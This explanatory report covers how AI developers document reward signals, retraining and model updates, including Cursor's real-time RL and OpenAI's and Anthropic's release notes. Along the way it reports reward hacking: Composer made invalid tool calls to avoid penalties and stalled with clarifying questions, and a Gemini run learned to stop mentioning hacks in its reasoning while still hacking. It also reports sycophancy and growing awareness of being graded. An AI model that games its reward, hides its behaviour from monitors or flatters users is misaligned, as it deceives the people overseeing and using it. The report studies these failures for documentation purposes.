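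Other fields are blank, including the one on how the reward's components are measured. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model or how it would weigh users' data against the labels it had paid for. It had also named no events that would trigger an update, so the authors suggested one, a scandal like the one over Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Under "Changelog" they advised designers to write down what they expect from each scheduled change and to check those expectations at the next update. The log lists no changes to BlenderBot 3 because there had been none by January 2023.

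The report was useful mainly for listing what Meta had not decided or not disclosed. A reader of BlenderBot's model card might not have noticed that nobody outside the company knew when Meta would next retrain the bot, or toward what goal.

### What the other two examples add

The MovieLens report has the only log of real changes to a running system. Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed the log from a published history, and its 13 entries run from August 1997 to March 2015. Many record new features or datasets, and some record changes to the recommender itself, such as the 2003 switch to a new algorithm and half-star ratings.

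Version 4.0, in November 2014, also changed the optimization target. The site had ranked films by predicted rating alone, and it now used popularity as well. The report mentions this change under performance metrics, but the log entry for version 4.0 omits it. The entry records the removal of a drop-down menu and the end of the requirement that new users rate 15 films first. The reason for ending that requirement appears only in the section on engineering tricks, which says that the task took 6.8 minutes on average and that 12.6 per cent of users never finished it. A reader who relied on the log would miss the only change to the reward that the report describes, so a log needs a separate place for such changes.

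The report on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has "N/A" for its change log and lists several technical details as undocumented by DeepMind. It also includes two unusual oversight metrics, which track whether human opponents improve and whether their style of play changes. Fan Hui, a professional Go player, credited practice against AlphaGo, MuZero's predecessor, with raising his world ranking from about 600th to 300th in three months. This improvement is a beneficial form of exogenous feedback that the program's own measure of success, its win rate, does not capture.

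### Reward Reports as evidence in law

In the whitepaper, Gilbert and colleagues had three audiences in mind besides the designers: trade and commerce regulators, agencies that set standards, and civil society groups that study the unexpected effects of AI. They also hoped that people harmed by a system could use the reports in court as "design receipts".

They matched each kind of feedback to a branch of law. The strongest match is between behaviour feedback and liability. Under a negligence rule, a designer is at fault for failing to prevent foreseeable harm, so a dated record of what the designer expected would be directly relevant. They paired exogenous feedback with administrative law. They paired control feedback with antitrust because a firm might come to control a whole domain, as when one company's self-driving fleet manages a city's traffic. This concern is real but has little to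 do with control feedback in the thermostat's sense.

### Could user complaints supply the missing measurements?

Mehta and colleagues praised Reward Reports but found that the reports could not track a system's performance on key metrics over time. Two of the critics were close to the project: Gilbert, who co-wrote the critique, and Mehta, who had helped write the BlenderBot report. Their criticism is largely right, because the template has no place for a series of results, and a reader may see only the latest ones. Oversight metrics and thresholds depend on someone measuring the system regularly.

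As a remedy, they proposed an interface that would collect complaints continuously, much as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints about banks. Someone would then evaluate the complaints along standard metrics, and the results would go into regular editions of the Reward Report. For the metrics, they pointed to HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that scores models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

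The two parts do not fit together well. HELM can compare models because it gives each one the same tasks under the same conditions, whereas complaints arise from whatever people were doing. A complaint about an insulting reply could go under toxicity, but calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, can only be measured over many answers, including the ones nobody complained about.

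The number of complaints also depends on which users report problems. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) cites studies of existing reporting systems in which different groups often reported different types of problems at different rates. Suppose one group of users receives 100 bad answers and reports one in ten, while another receives 400 and reports one in fifty. The developer gets ten complaints from the first group and eight from the second, and may conclude that the first is served worse. Trends over time can mislead too, since moving the complaint button could double the number of complaints even if the model hasn't changed.

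The cases of 2025 and 2026 suggest limits to what the remedy would catch. It would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery for a while, because none of HELM's seven metrics covers flattery and people who enjoy it have little reason to complain. Claude Code users did complain, and they were right, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation.

The parts work better separately. Running a fixed set of tests on the live system at regular intervals would produce the series of results that Mehta and colleagues wanted, provided the testers also measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Complaints can then help the testers decide which tests to add. For example, a dozen messages about goblins are a good reason to measure how common goblins are, although the messages alone are little evidence of that.

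### Has anyone kept a Reward Report up to date?

None of the four published examples shows a developer maintaining a report while running a system. To gather more examples from the wider community, Gilbert and colleagues set up a public collection on GitHub and invited researchers to draft reports at a four-hour workshop at Brown University in June 2022. It is unclear whether anyone has kept a report current since then.

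The project's website seems poorly maintained. In January 2026, the home page was still advertising for interns, and the Reward Reports team page still described Lambert as about to join DeepMind for the summer of 2021.

In the Hugging Face introduction, Lambert explains that many of the most influential systems belong to largely unregulated private companies, so the burden of documenting them falls on the public. Relying on volunteers is difficult because the public cannot see the reward signals. Even with help from Meta's team, Gilbert and colleagues could not complete the report on BlenderBot, which was unusually open for a commercial chatbot.

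*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) cites Reward Reports only in passing, as one of several documentation formats, but it proposes a stricter version of update triggers. A change that shifts a model's scores or refusals beyond a set threshold, or gives it a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts would require new documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a safety classifier or the available tools would require a log entry within a fixed time.

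These triggers would remove the discretion that let the officials in the Project Flow story wait. However, Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and warn that developers might optimise for the test prompts. They also do not include reward signals in their list of components. If a developer gave user ratings more weight and released the resulting model under the old name, the change would set off a trigger only if it showed up in the model's measured behaviour. The public might then learn that the model had changed, but not that the developer had changed what it was training the model to do.

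## What should a log of optimization targets record when a model is retrained often?

Cursor, a code editor company, trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues described the method, which they call real-time RL, in March 2026. The weights can change several times a day while the training goal stays the same, so anyone keeping a log has to decide which changes to record.

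### How Cursor retrains Composer

Developers mostly train coding agents in simulation. They build copies of programmers' computers, set the model tasks there and score the results. Cursor does this too, but Jackson and colleagues found the user much harder to simulate than the computer. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

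Each round of real-time RL has four steps:

1. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, and converts the users' reactions into reward signals.
2. The training software calculates how to adjust the weights in response and produces a new checkpoint.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant drops in performance.
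4. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and begins collecting sessions with it.

Cursor keeps each training round to about five hours because training is most reliable when the model being trained also produced the sessions. Using sessions from an older model raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and waiting time by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the first two measures were also part of the reward. If they were, the test is weaker evidence, for the same reason that user ratings were a poor check on GPT-4o. A log that listed the reward signals next to the test measures would show whether they overlapped.

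### A product decision inside a reward

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version. Tab gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

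0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so training pushes Tab to make no suggestion below that level. Choosing the three numbers therefore means deciding how often Cursor may interrupt people. If an engineer changed the penalty from −0.25 to −0.5, the expected reward would become 1.25p − 0.5, and the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. Users would see far fewer suggestions after this change to a single number. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

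To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. It relies on this equation:

∇J = E[ r(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is Tab's action, r is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gives that action. ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the weights, and E is an average over many requests. In effect, training makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. The average has to be over actions that the current model took, so Cursor needs new data after every update. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

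The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the suggestions Tab stopped making were mostly ones that people would have rejected.

GitHub's Copilot, a competing product, handled the same problem differently. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite a 2022 analysis in which Parth Thakkar found that Copilot used a separate small model to score each situation on 11 features, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. An engineer can change a filter like that without any training. A log limited to reward signals would include Tab's threshold but omit Copilot's, though both affect the user in the same way.

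### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer's training produced two reward hacks. The first arose because Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward.

Some invented numbers show why a broken tool call could be better for Composer than an honest attempt at a hard task. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Discarding an example with a broken tool call has much the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, which is higher. The designers had deliberately given silence a reward of 0 in Tab, but in Composer they created a zero by accident, through a discarding rule that most engineers would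 probably have classed as data cleaning. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the share.

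Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time RL makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will react badly to cheating, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. This is true of broken tool calls, which are useless to everyone, but it is less convincing for behaviour that users enjoy, such as the flattery that GPT-4o's users gave a thumbs-up. The argument is explicitly conditional on the reward capturing what users want, and it is doubtful whether the reward does.

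Both fixes changed what Cursor was training Composer to do, so both belong in a log of optimization targets, even though an engineer might describe the first as a bug fix. The log should also include the rules for discarding examples, because even an exact formula for the reward would not have shown that some failures were discarded before the reward was calculated.

### When does a new weight change the model's behaviour?

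In the simplest kind of optimization target, the developer multiplies each signal's score rᵢ by its weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

In an invented example, a chatbot has two signals, a primary one for the quality of the answer and another for user ratings. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

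- Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Above that, training favours flattery.

The size of a change in weight is therefore a poor guide to its effect. A developer could raise the weight of ratings from 5 to 25 per cent without changing which of these replies scores higher, but going from 25 to 30 per cent would reverse the order. The weight at which the order reverses depends on the pair of replies. If one reply leads by a on the primary signal and the other leads by b on ratings, that weight is w = a/(a + b), which here is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent.

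Before any training, a developer can run a quick test by scoring several thousand stored pairs of replies under the old and new weights and counting how often the preferred reply changes. Someone should then read a sample of the changed pairs to find out what the newly preferred replies have in common. The test cannot cover replies that no model has written yet, which training will eventually produce.

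### An example of a log entry

The following entry is invented. It describes a chatbot whose developer retrains it every five hours and decides to give user ratings more weight.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Target 14 replaces target 13 on 3 March |
| Old signals and weights | 0.90 × primary signal + 0.10 × user ratings |
| New signals and weights | 0.65 × primary signal + 0.35 × user ratings |
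| Discarded data | Conversations without a rating, as before |
| Reason | Users complain that answers are curt. Thumbs-down ratings have risen from 6 to 8 per cent |
| Expected effect | Thumbs-down ratings below 6 per cent within two weeks, with no loss of accuracy |
| Known weakness | Ratings tend to reward agreement. The preferred reply changed in 900 of 10,000 stored pairs, and in 640 of these the new winner agreed more with the user |
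| Tests before release | Accuracy and safety unchanged. The first checkpoint endorsed users' mistakes in 13 per cent of test conversations, up from 11. The limit is 15 |
| Approver | Head of training. One tester objected, citing the 640 pairs |
| Rollback point | Last checkpoint of 2 March, together with target 13 |
| Observed effect, 17 March | Thumbs-down ratings at 5.5 per cent. The model now endorses mistakes in 21 per cent of test conversations |
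| Decision | Roll back. Exclude ratings collected since 3 March from further training |

The chatbot passed its test on 3 March but was well over the limit by 17 March. The developer had tested only the first checkpoint, and training pushed each of the about 67 that followed further toward the new target. A test before release covers most of a new target's effects for months if the model is retrained twice a year, but only for the first five hours if it is retrained every five hours. The field for observed effects therefore needs a deadline for filling it in, and probably several.

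The developer has to record each update's expected effect in the log before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily point to a fall in thumbs-down ratings and call the update a success. The entry should also include any objections. A written note of testers' unease about GPT-4o, for example, would have given later reviewers a specific concern to investigate.

A rollback also involves more than restoring the old weights. If the developer restored the last checkpoint of 2 March but left target 14 in place, the next round of training would start moving the model back toward flattery within hours. The invented developer also excludes the ratings collected between that checkpoint and the rollback, since they come from conversations with an increasingly flattering model.

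The observed effect is the hardest field to fill in honestly, because in two weeks a developer may also change the system prompt and the data, and users may start asking for different things. Developers usually address this by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on a model that they continue to train toward the old target, and comparing that group with the other users. This requires a second training run. Researchers are also trying to trace the effects of training more directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how far different training pressures make a trait more common. Methods like this might eventually let a developer write "the ratings signal caused most of the increase" instead of only "the increase followed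 the change". The framework dates from December 2026, so developers have had no time to use it for documentation.

### Logging the reward as the software computes it

A log entry written by a person describes the reward people meant to give, which may differ from the one the software computes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that in one training run Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking or more serious problems.

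Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. As training went on, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, but the model did not stop hacking. Features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

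In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. One small run is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the direction makes sense, because it is easier for a model to stop mentioning a shortcut than to solve a hard problem without it.

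If Google had logged this target as "penalty for reward hacking", the entry would have accurately described what the engineers wanted. A reader who then saw mentions of hacking fall by 61 per cent would have concluded that the penalty was working.

Other companies have made similar mistakes with released models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought (the model's written reasoning) to Anthropic's reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer examples near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the earlier error.

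OpenAI has also graded reasoning by accident. It investigated whether this had made its models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence mostly reassuring and said that OpenAI's investigation removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI has built a system that should prevent a repeat. The contrast with Google's run is a good reason to record how many examples an error affected and how they were rewarded, because "the grader saw some reasoning" could describe a harmless accident or a serious one.

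The training software would log the reward as computed by saving a random sample of examples from each round. For each example, it would store the exact text given to each reward signal, the signal's raw score and weight, the total reward, and whether a filter discarded the example. It would also store each signal's average and spread over the round, which would show whether a signal had stopped contributing or begun to dominate the others.

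Even a small sample can catch common errors. If 8 per cent of examples contain an error, a random sample of 50 has about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.92⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, though a reader still has to recognise the error. Rarer errors need an automatic test, because a sample of 50 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including an error that affects one example in a thousand. One such test changes only the reasoning in a stored example and recomputes the reward. If the policy is to leave reasoning ungraded, the total reward should stay exactly the same.

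### Three levels of record

Cursor could deploy about 1,750 versions of Composer a year at one checkpoint every five hours, and about 4,400 versions of Tab at one every two hours. Spending an hour documenting each version of Composer would take one person roughly a working year. A company could afford that, but almost every document would record the same target as the last one and the same reason for the update, the arrival of new data, and people would soon stop reading them.

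A better arrangement divides the work according to how often things change.

| What to record | Who writes it | How often | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint | The training software | Every few hours | Parent checkpoint, data, version of the target, rewards as computed, test results, times of deployment and withdrawal |
| Each change of target | A named person | When the target changes | Old and new signals and weights, reason, expected effect, tests, approver, observed effect, rollback point |
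| The update procedure | The team, with whoever oversees it | Once, with revisions when the procedure changes | What may change automatically, tests and limits, who can stop an update, what requires a person's decision |

The machine-written record is complete but doesn't explain the changes it shows. In Composer's case, it would have shown a growing share of discarded examples and a falling share of responses with edits, but an engineer would still have had to work out that Composer was avoiding bad scores. That explanation and the decision to change the reward belong in an entry written by a person.

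Software can identify changes of target more consistently than people, who will disagree about what counts and, when in a hurry, will be tempted to call everything a bug fix. Whenever anyone edits the reward code, the software can rescore a fixed set of stored examples, including ones the filters used to discard. If any score changes, or if an example moves in or out of training, the software blocks deployment of further checkpoints until someone writes a log entry. Comparing versions of the code would not be enough, because many reward signals come from language models, and a grading model behind a movable alias can change without any edit to the code that uses it.

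The procedure description covers everything that happens without anyone making a decision. Medical device regulators already approve such plans in advance. For Composer, a short version might record that Cursor retrains the model on users' sessions about every five hours, that the target stays fixed between logged changes, and that Cursor deploys a checkpoint only if its test results stay within stated limits.

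A model can get gradually worse over hundreds of updates without breaking those limits. Cursor tests each checkpoint to check that it isn't significantly worse than the previous one. Suppose a test can only detect drops of at least one percentage point, and each new checkpoint is 0.05 points worse than the last. Every checkpoint passes, but after 100 of them, or about three weeks, the model has lost five points. A developer can detect this decline by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed one, such as the version from the start of the quarter.

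Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a test wrongly rejects 1 per cent of harmless checkpoints, it will stop 17 or 18 a year at Cursor's fastest pace. Engineers who have seen a dozen false alarms may rerun the test until the checkpoint passes. The software should therefore log rejected checkpoints and repeated tests as well as the versions that go live.

### Registries and data lineage

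Engineers already have tools for the machine-written part of the log. A model registry is a database with an entry for every saved version, or checkpoint, of a model. Each entry typically includes the checkpoint's identifier, where its weights are stored, which training run produced it, its test results and whether it is in use. Data lineage is a record of where data came from, how it was processed and what the developer used it for. Together they let an engineer trace a bad checkpoint back to its data, or a bad batch of data to every checkpoint trained on it.

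In real-time RL, the second search can return a very long list. Each checkpoint produces the sessions that train the next one, so a faulty batch can influence every later version, much as mentions of goblins spread from one OpenAI model to the next. Lineage is only useful in this setting if each stored session includes the identifier of the checkpoint that produced it, and a long session may span two checkpoints.

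Ordinary registries usually record the settings of a training run, which may include the weights of the reward signals. They have no natural place for the reasons for a target, its expected effects or objections to it. The simplest solution is to include the target's number in each checkpoint's entry, so that 67 checkpoints trained toward target 14 can all refer to one explanation of it.

Storage is less of an obstacle than the size of the models suggests. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped Cursor build the infrastructure for Composer 2, described a model of about one terabyte whose weights were updated every five to ten minutes during training. Cursor had to send each new version quickly to four clusters in different parts of the world. Only some of the weights change at each step, so the engineers sent just the differences, which might be 20 times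 smaller than the full model. The receiving cluster could then rebuild the new version bit for bit.

This method was built to make training faster, but it would also suit an archive. Storing 1,750 full copies of such a model would take 1,750 terabytes. Storing one full copy and 1,749 sets of differences would take about 90, if the differences between deployed checkpoints were equally small. They may well be larger, because more can change in five hours than in ten minutes. A careful developer would also store an extra full copy now and then in case a set of differences is corrupted.

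Old checkpoints are worth keeping because researchers invent new tests. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters to anyone who relies on that reasoning for monitoring. Nobody knew this at release because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures it, did not exist yet. Researchers could find out later only because the model was still available. If a developer deletes each checkpoint after five hours, researchers cannot run tests on it that are invented the following year.

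Keeping the data is harder to justify. Composer's sessions contain its customers' code, and customers may have a right to have it deleted. A developer that deletes the sessions and keeps only their identifiers, dates and scores preserves the lineage, but can no longer rescore those examples under a new target or check what a grader was given. Keeping a small sample, with users' permission, seems a reasonable compromise.

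Jackson and colleagues expect two developments that would complicate the records. As agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often, but on complete results. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer specialised for particular organisations or types of work. Composer would then have several branches of checkpoints instead of a single sequence, and a customer reporting a fault would need to know which branch it had been using.

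### Models that update themselves on a cycle

Cursor's engineers run the retraining process and could stop it, whereas Google researchers have proposed a language model that would learn as part of its normal operation. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares today's models to people who cannot form new memories, because nothing from a conversation passes into the weights. Further training can add knowledge, but repeated updates often cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets much worse at things it could do before.

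The model alternates between two phases. While awake, it takes in new information, and different blocks of its weights update at different rates. A fast block might change after every short stretch of text, and a slow one only rarely. During sleep, the model receives little or no new input. It first activates some unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned, which moves the knowledge into more stable weights. Then, in a stage called dreaming, it generates its own practice material and trains on it with reinforcement learning, without human supervision.

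Behrouz and colleagues tested the method on absorbing new facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and learning a series of tasks, and reported that the results support the value of sleep. The method is a research design, and Google has not announced a product that uses it.

Even a complete record of the reward formula would not show what such a model was learning. During the first stage of sleep, a smaller version of the model writes some text, the software hides part of it, and a larger version tries to continue it. The reward depends on how closely the continuation matches the original. A developer could record that rule once and the record would remain accurate for years, but what the rule rewards would change with every cycle because the standard of comparison is the model's own latest state.

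Most of the documentation would have to describe the retraining procedure: how often the model is retrained, what data it may learn from, which tests it must pass afterward, and which earlier version is restored if it fails. The software could save the weight changes and a sample of the training data after each retraining. People would still write an entry when they changed the reward rule, but that might happen rarely.

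Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the work to a wider audience on 27 October 2026. Forrester (2026), in *Google's Next Update Won't Touch the Index, and Nobody Will Announce It*, argued that if the method reaches a product, the knowledge cutoff will change on a schedule that outsiders cannot see. The prediction that nobody will announce the updates is a guess about Google's choices, since the company could easily publish the schedule and the date of the last sleep cycle. But a model card that gave a single cutoff date would be out of date after the first cycle.

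## What do AI developers publish about updates today?

The large AI developers announce new models, and several also publish dated notes on smaller changes. The notes usually describe how a model's replies will differ, but they rarely mention the reward signals that caused the difference.

AI developers release models often, so the people who document them have a lot to keep up with. OpenAI released six general-purpose models between 22 September and 17 November 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, counted four from Google in the seven weeks to 18 November. Anthropic's *Release notes* list five between 28 May and 1 September.

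### OpenAI's release notes

OpenAI announces updates on several pages. Besides the changelog for software developers, it keeps release notes for ChatGPT, which mostly cover features such as flashcards and new ways to pay. Its *Model Release Notes* are the closest thing to a public change log for the models themselves. They cover new and retired models, updates to existing ones, some changes to system prompts and thinking time, and revisions of the Model Spec.

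OpenAI's entry of 4 February 2026 is among the most informative. On 10 January, OpenAI had shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking "as we observed users prefer faster responses". OpenAI said the same update had accidentally shortened the Extended setting, which people choose for longer thinking. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. A subscriber who had noticed worse answers in January could match them to a dated change, but OpenAI published the entry 25 days after the first change.

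The entry of 28 May 2026 is much vaguer. OpenAI said it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant "to improve response style and quality", almost the same words it had used for GPT-5.2 Instant in February. It added that replies would be easier to read and less often too long, and that the model would lose canvas, a feature for writing and coding. It gave no test results. Short entries can be specific. On 16 March, OpenAI said in one sentence that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", a change any user could check.

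None of these entries names a reward signal. In the closest one, from 3 March, OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. This could mean that OpenAI trained the model on users' ratings, or that staff read complaints and wrote better examples. Readers have good reason to want to know which, given the sycophantic update of April 2025.

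The notes also have gaps. They list the retirement of GPT-5.1 and two updates to GPT-5.2 Instant, but not the launch of either model in ChatGPT. A single name in the notes can also refer to several models. When OpenAI introduced "GPT-6" in ChatGPT on 7 October, most paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, while the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise of May 2025?

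After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce its updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each. The entry for the sycophantic update itself, preserved in an older copy of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, had mentioned better problem-solving in science and better timing in saving memories. Here are the main changes to existing models and their settings that OpenAI has disclosed since:

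| Date of change | What changed | What OpenAI published | Known limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1 June 2025 | o4-mini, to adjust the length of replies | Nothing until it withdrew the update on 6 June | None, but a reason for the withdrawal |
| 7 June 2025 | Advanced Voice | More natural speech and better translation | Uneven audio quality and stray sounds |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better responses to people in distress | None |
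| 10 January and 3 February 2026 | Thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking | Dates and reasons, on 4 February | One accidental change, since reversed |
| 22 January 2026 | System prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant | A more conversational tone | None |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured tone and clearer advice | None |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers | None |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better style and quality | Loss of the canvas feature |
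| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat | A separate article with error rates | None in the article, which refers readers to a system card |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 in Chat | More concise and less flattering replies | None |

OpenAI has therefore kept the first half of its promise, with some exceptions, but has mostly not kept the second. Only the voice update came with the promised kind of explanation, including a warning that users might hear sounds resembling advertisements or background music. A new model, o3-pro, also had a limitations section that June, but that section listed missing features.

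In the clearest breach, OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini without an entry, then withdrew it within a week because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Users learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI may have made other unannounced updates that it never had to withdraw, and nobody outside the company can count them.

The August update has the fullest description, but it isn't on the page where a reader would look for it. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, in which answers with at least one factual error were 68 per cent less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Because the comparison is with a different model, it doesn't show how much the update changed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not change the GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex or in Work, ChatGPT's section for longer tasks, so the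 update left two versions with the same name.

The October entry has a different weakness. It omits how flattering the old version was and whether the main model for subscribers has the same fault. It does specify who gets the model that flatters users less: people on the free and cheapest plans, people who haven't signed in, and other subscribers once they reach their message limits. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes for that day describe larger usage allowances but don't mention the change.

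Even a brief note can help outside researchers explain changes they observe in a model. Kirgis and colleagues found that the GPT-5 model in ChatGPT handled simulated delusions far better in early October 2025 than in mid-August. In its entry of 3 October, OpenAI reported training GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress, which is a plausible explanation for the improvement.

### Retirement notices

OpenAI gives dates for most model retirements, but the notice varies widely. In May 2026 it gave 90 days' notice to users of o3 and 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5. On 29 January 2026 it confirmed that GPT-4o would be removed from ChatGPT 15 days later. These dates apply to ChatGPT, and software developers often keep access for longer.

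When a developer retires a model, the model can change in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models, so a user talking to GPT-5.1 Instant would get the next reply from GPT-5.3 Instant. A dated notice lets that user work out why the tone has changed.

### Anthropic's system cards and their corrections

Anthropic puts most of its detail into system cards. In its release notes for the Claude apps, it usually announces a new model in a sentence or two and links to an article. It doesn't always explain major events there either. On 12 June 2026 it wrote that it had suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and on 1 July that it was restoring access. Both times it referred readers to a separate statement.

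Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, is 319 pages long and begins with a changelog. The changelog records the document's errors more carefully than most AI documents do. Some entries are trivial, such as a switch to American spelling, but others are important. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected its summary of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the report. It also admitted that it ran the published tests for one benchmark before making a grading change that the card had described.

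The changelog lists changes to the card and any changes to the safeguards that affect it, but not the history of training. In the section on training, Anthropic names broad types of data and says that later training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, but it gives no reward signals or weights. It does report some effects of training, including that the model became more aware of being graded as training went on.

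The card also shows why readers need to know about prompts. Anthropic found that the new model responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reports that it largely fixed this, along with some child safety problems, by editing the system prompt on claude.ai. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to that prompt do not apply to the service for software developers. A company that builds its own chatbot on the model would therefore have to supply similar instructions itself.

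When Anthropic updated the model twelve weeks later, it wrote a new *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In 2024 it had documented the change from Claude 3 to 3.5 in an addendum. A new card is easier to read than a card with several supplements, but readers have to find the differences themselves.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within hours researchers were complaining about a paragraph in the system card. Anthropic has since replaced the paragraph, but Willison copied part of the original into *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). The original paragraph described safeguards for requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and the safeguards "will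 not be visible to the user". When Fable 5 received a dangerous request about biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, it visibly handed the user over to a weaker model.

Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction), or fine-tuning a small set of extra weights. It wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might have weaker safety measures. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

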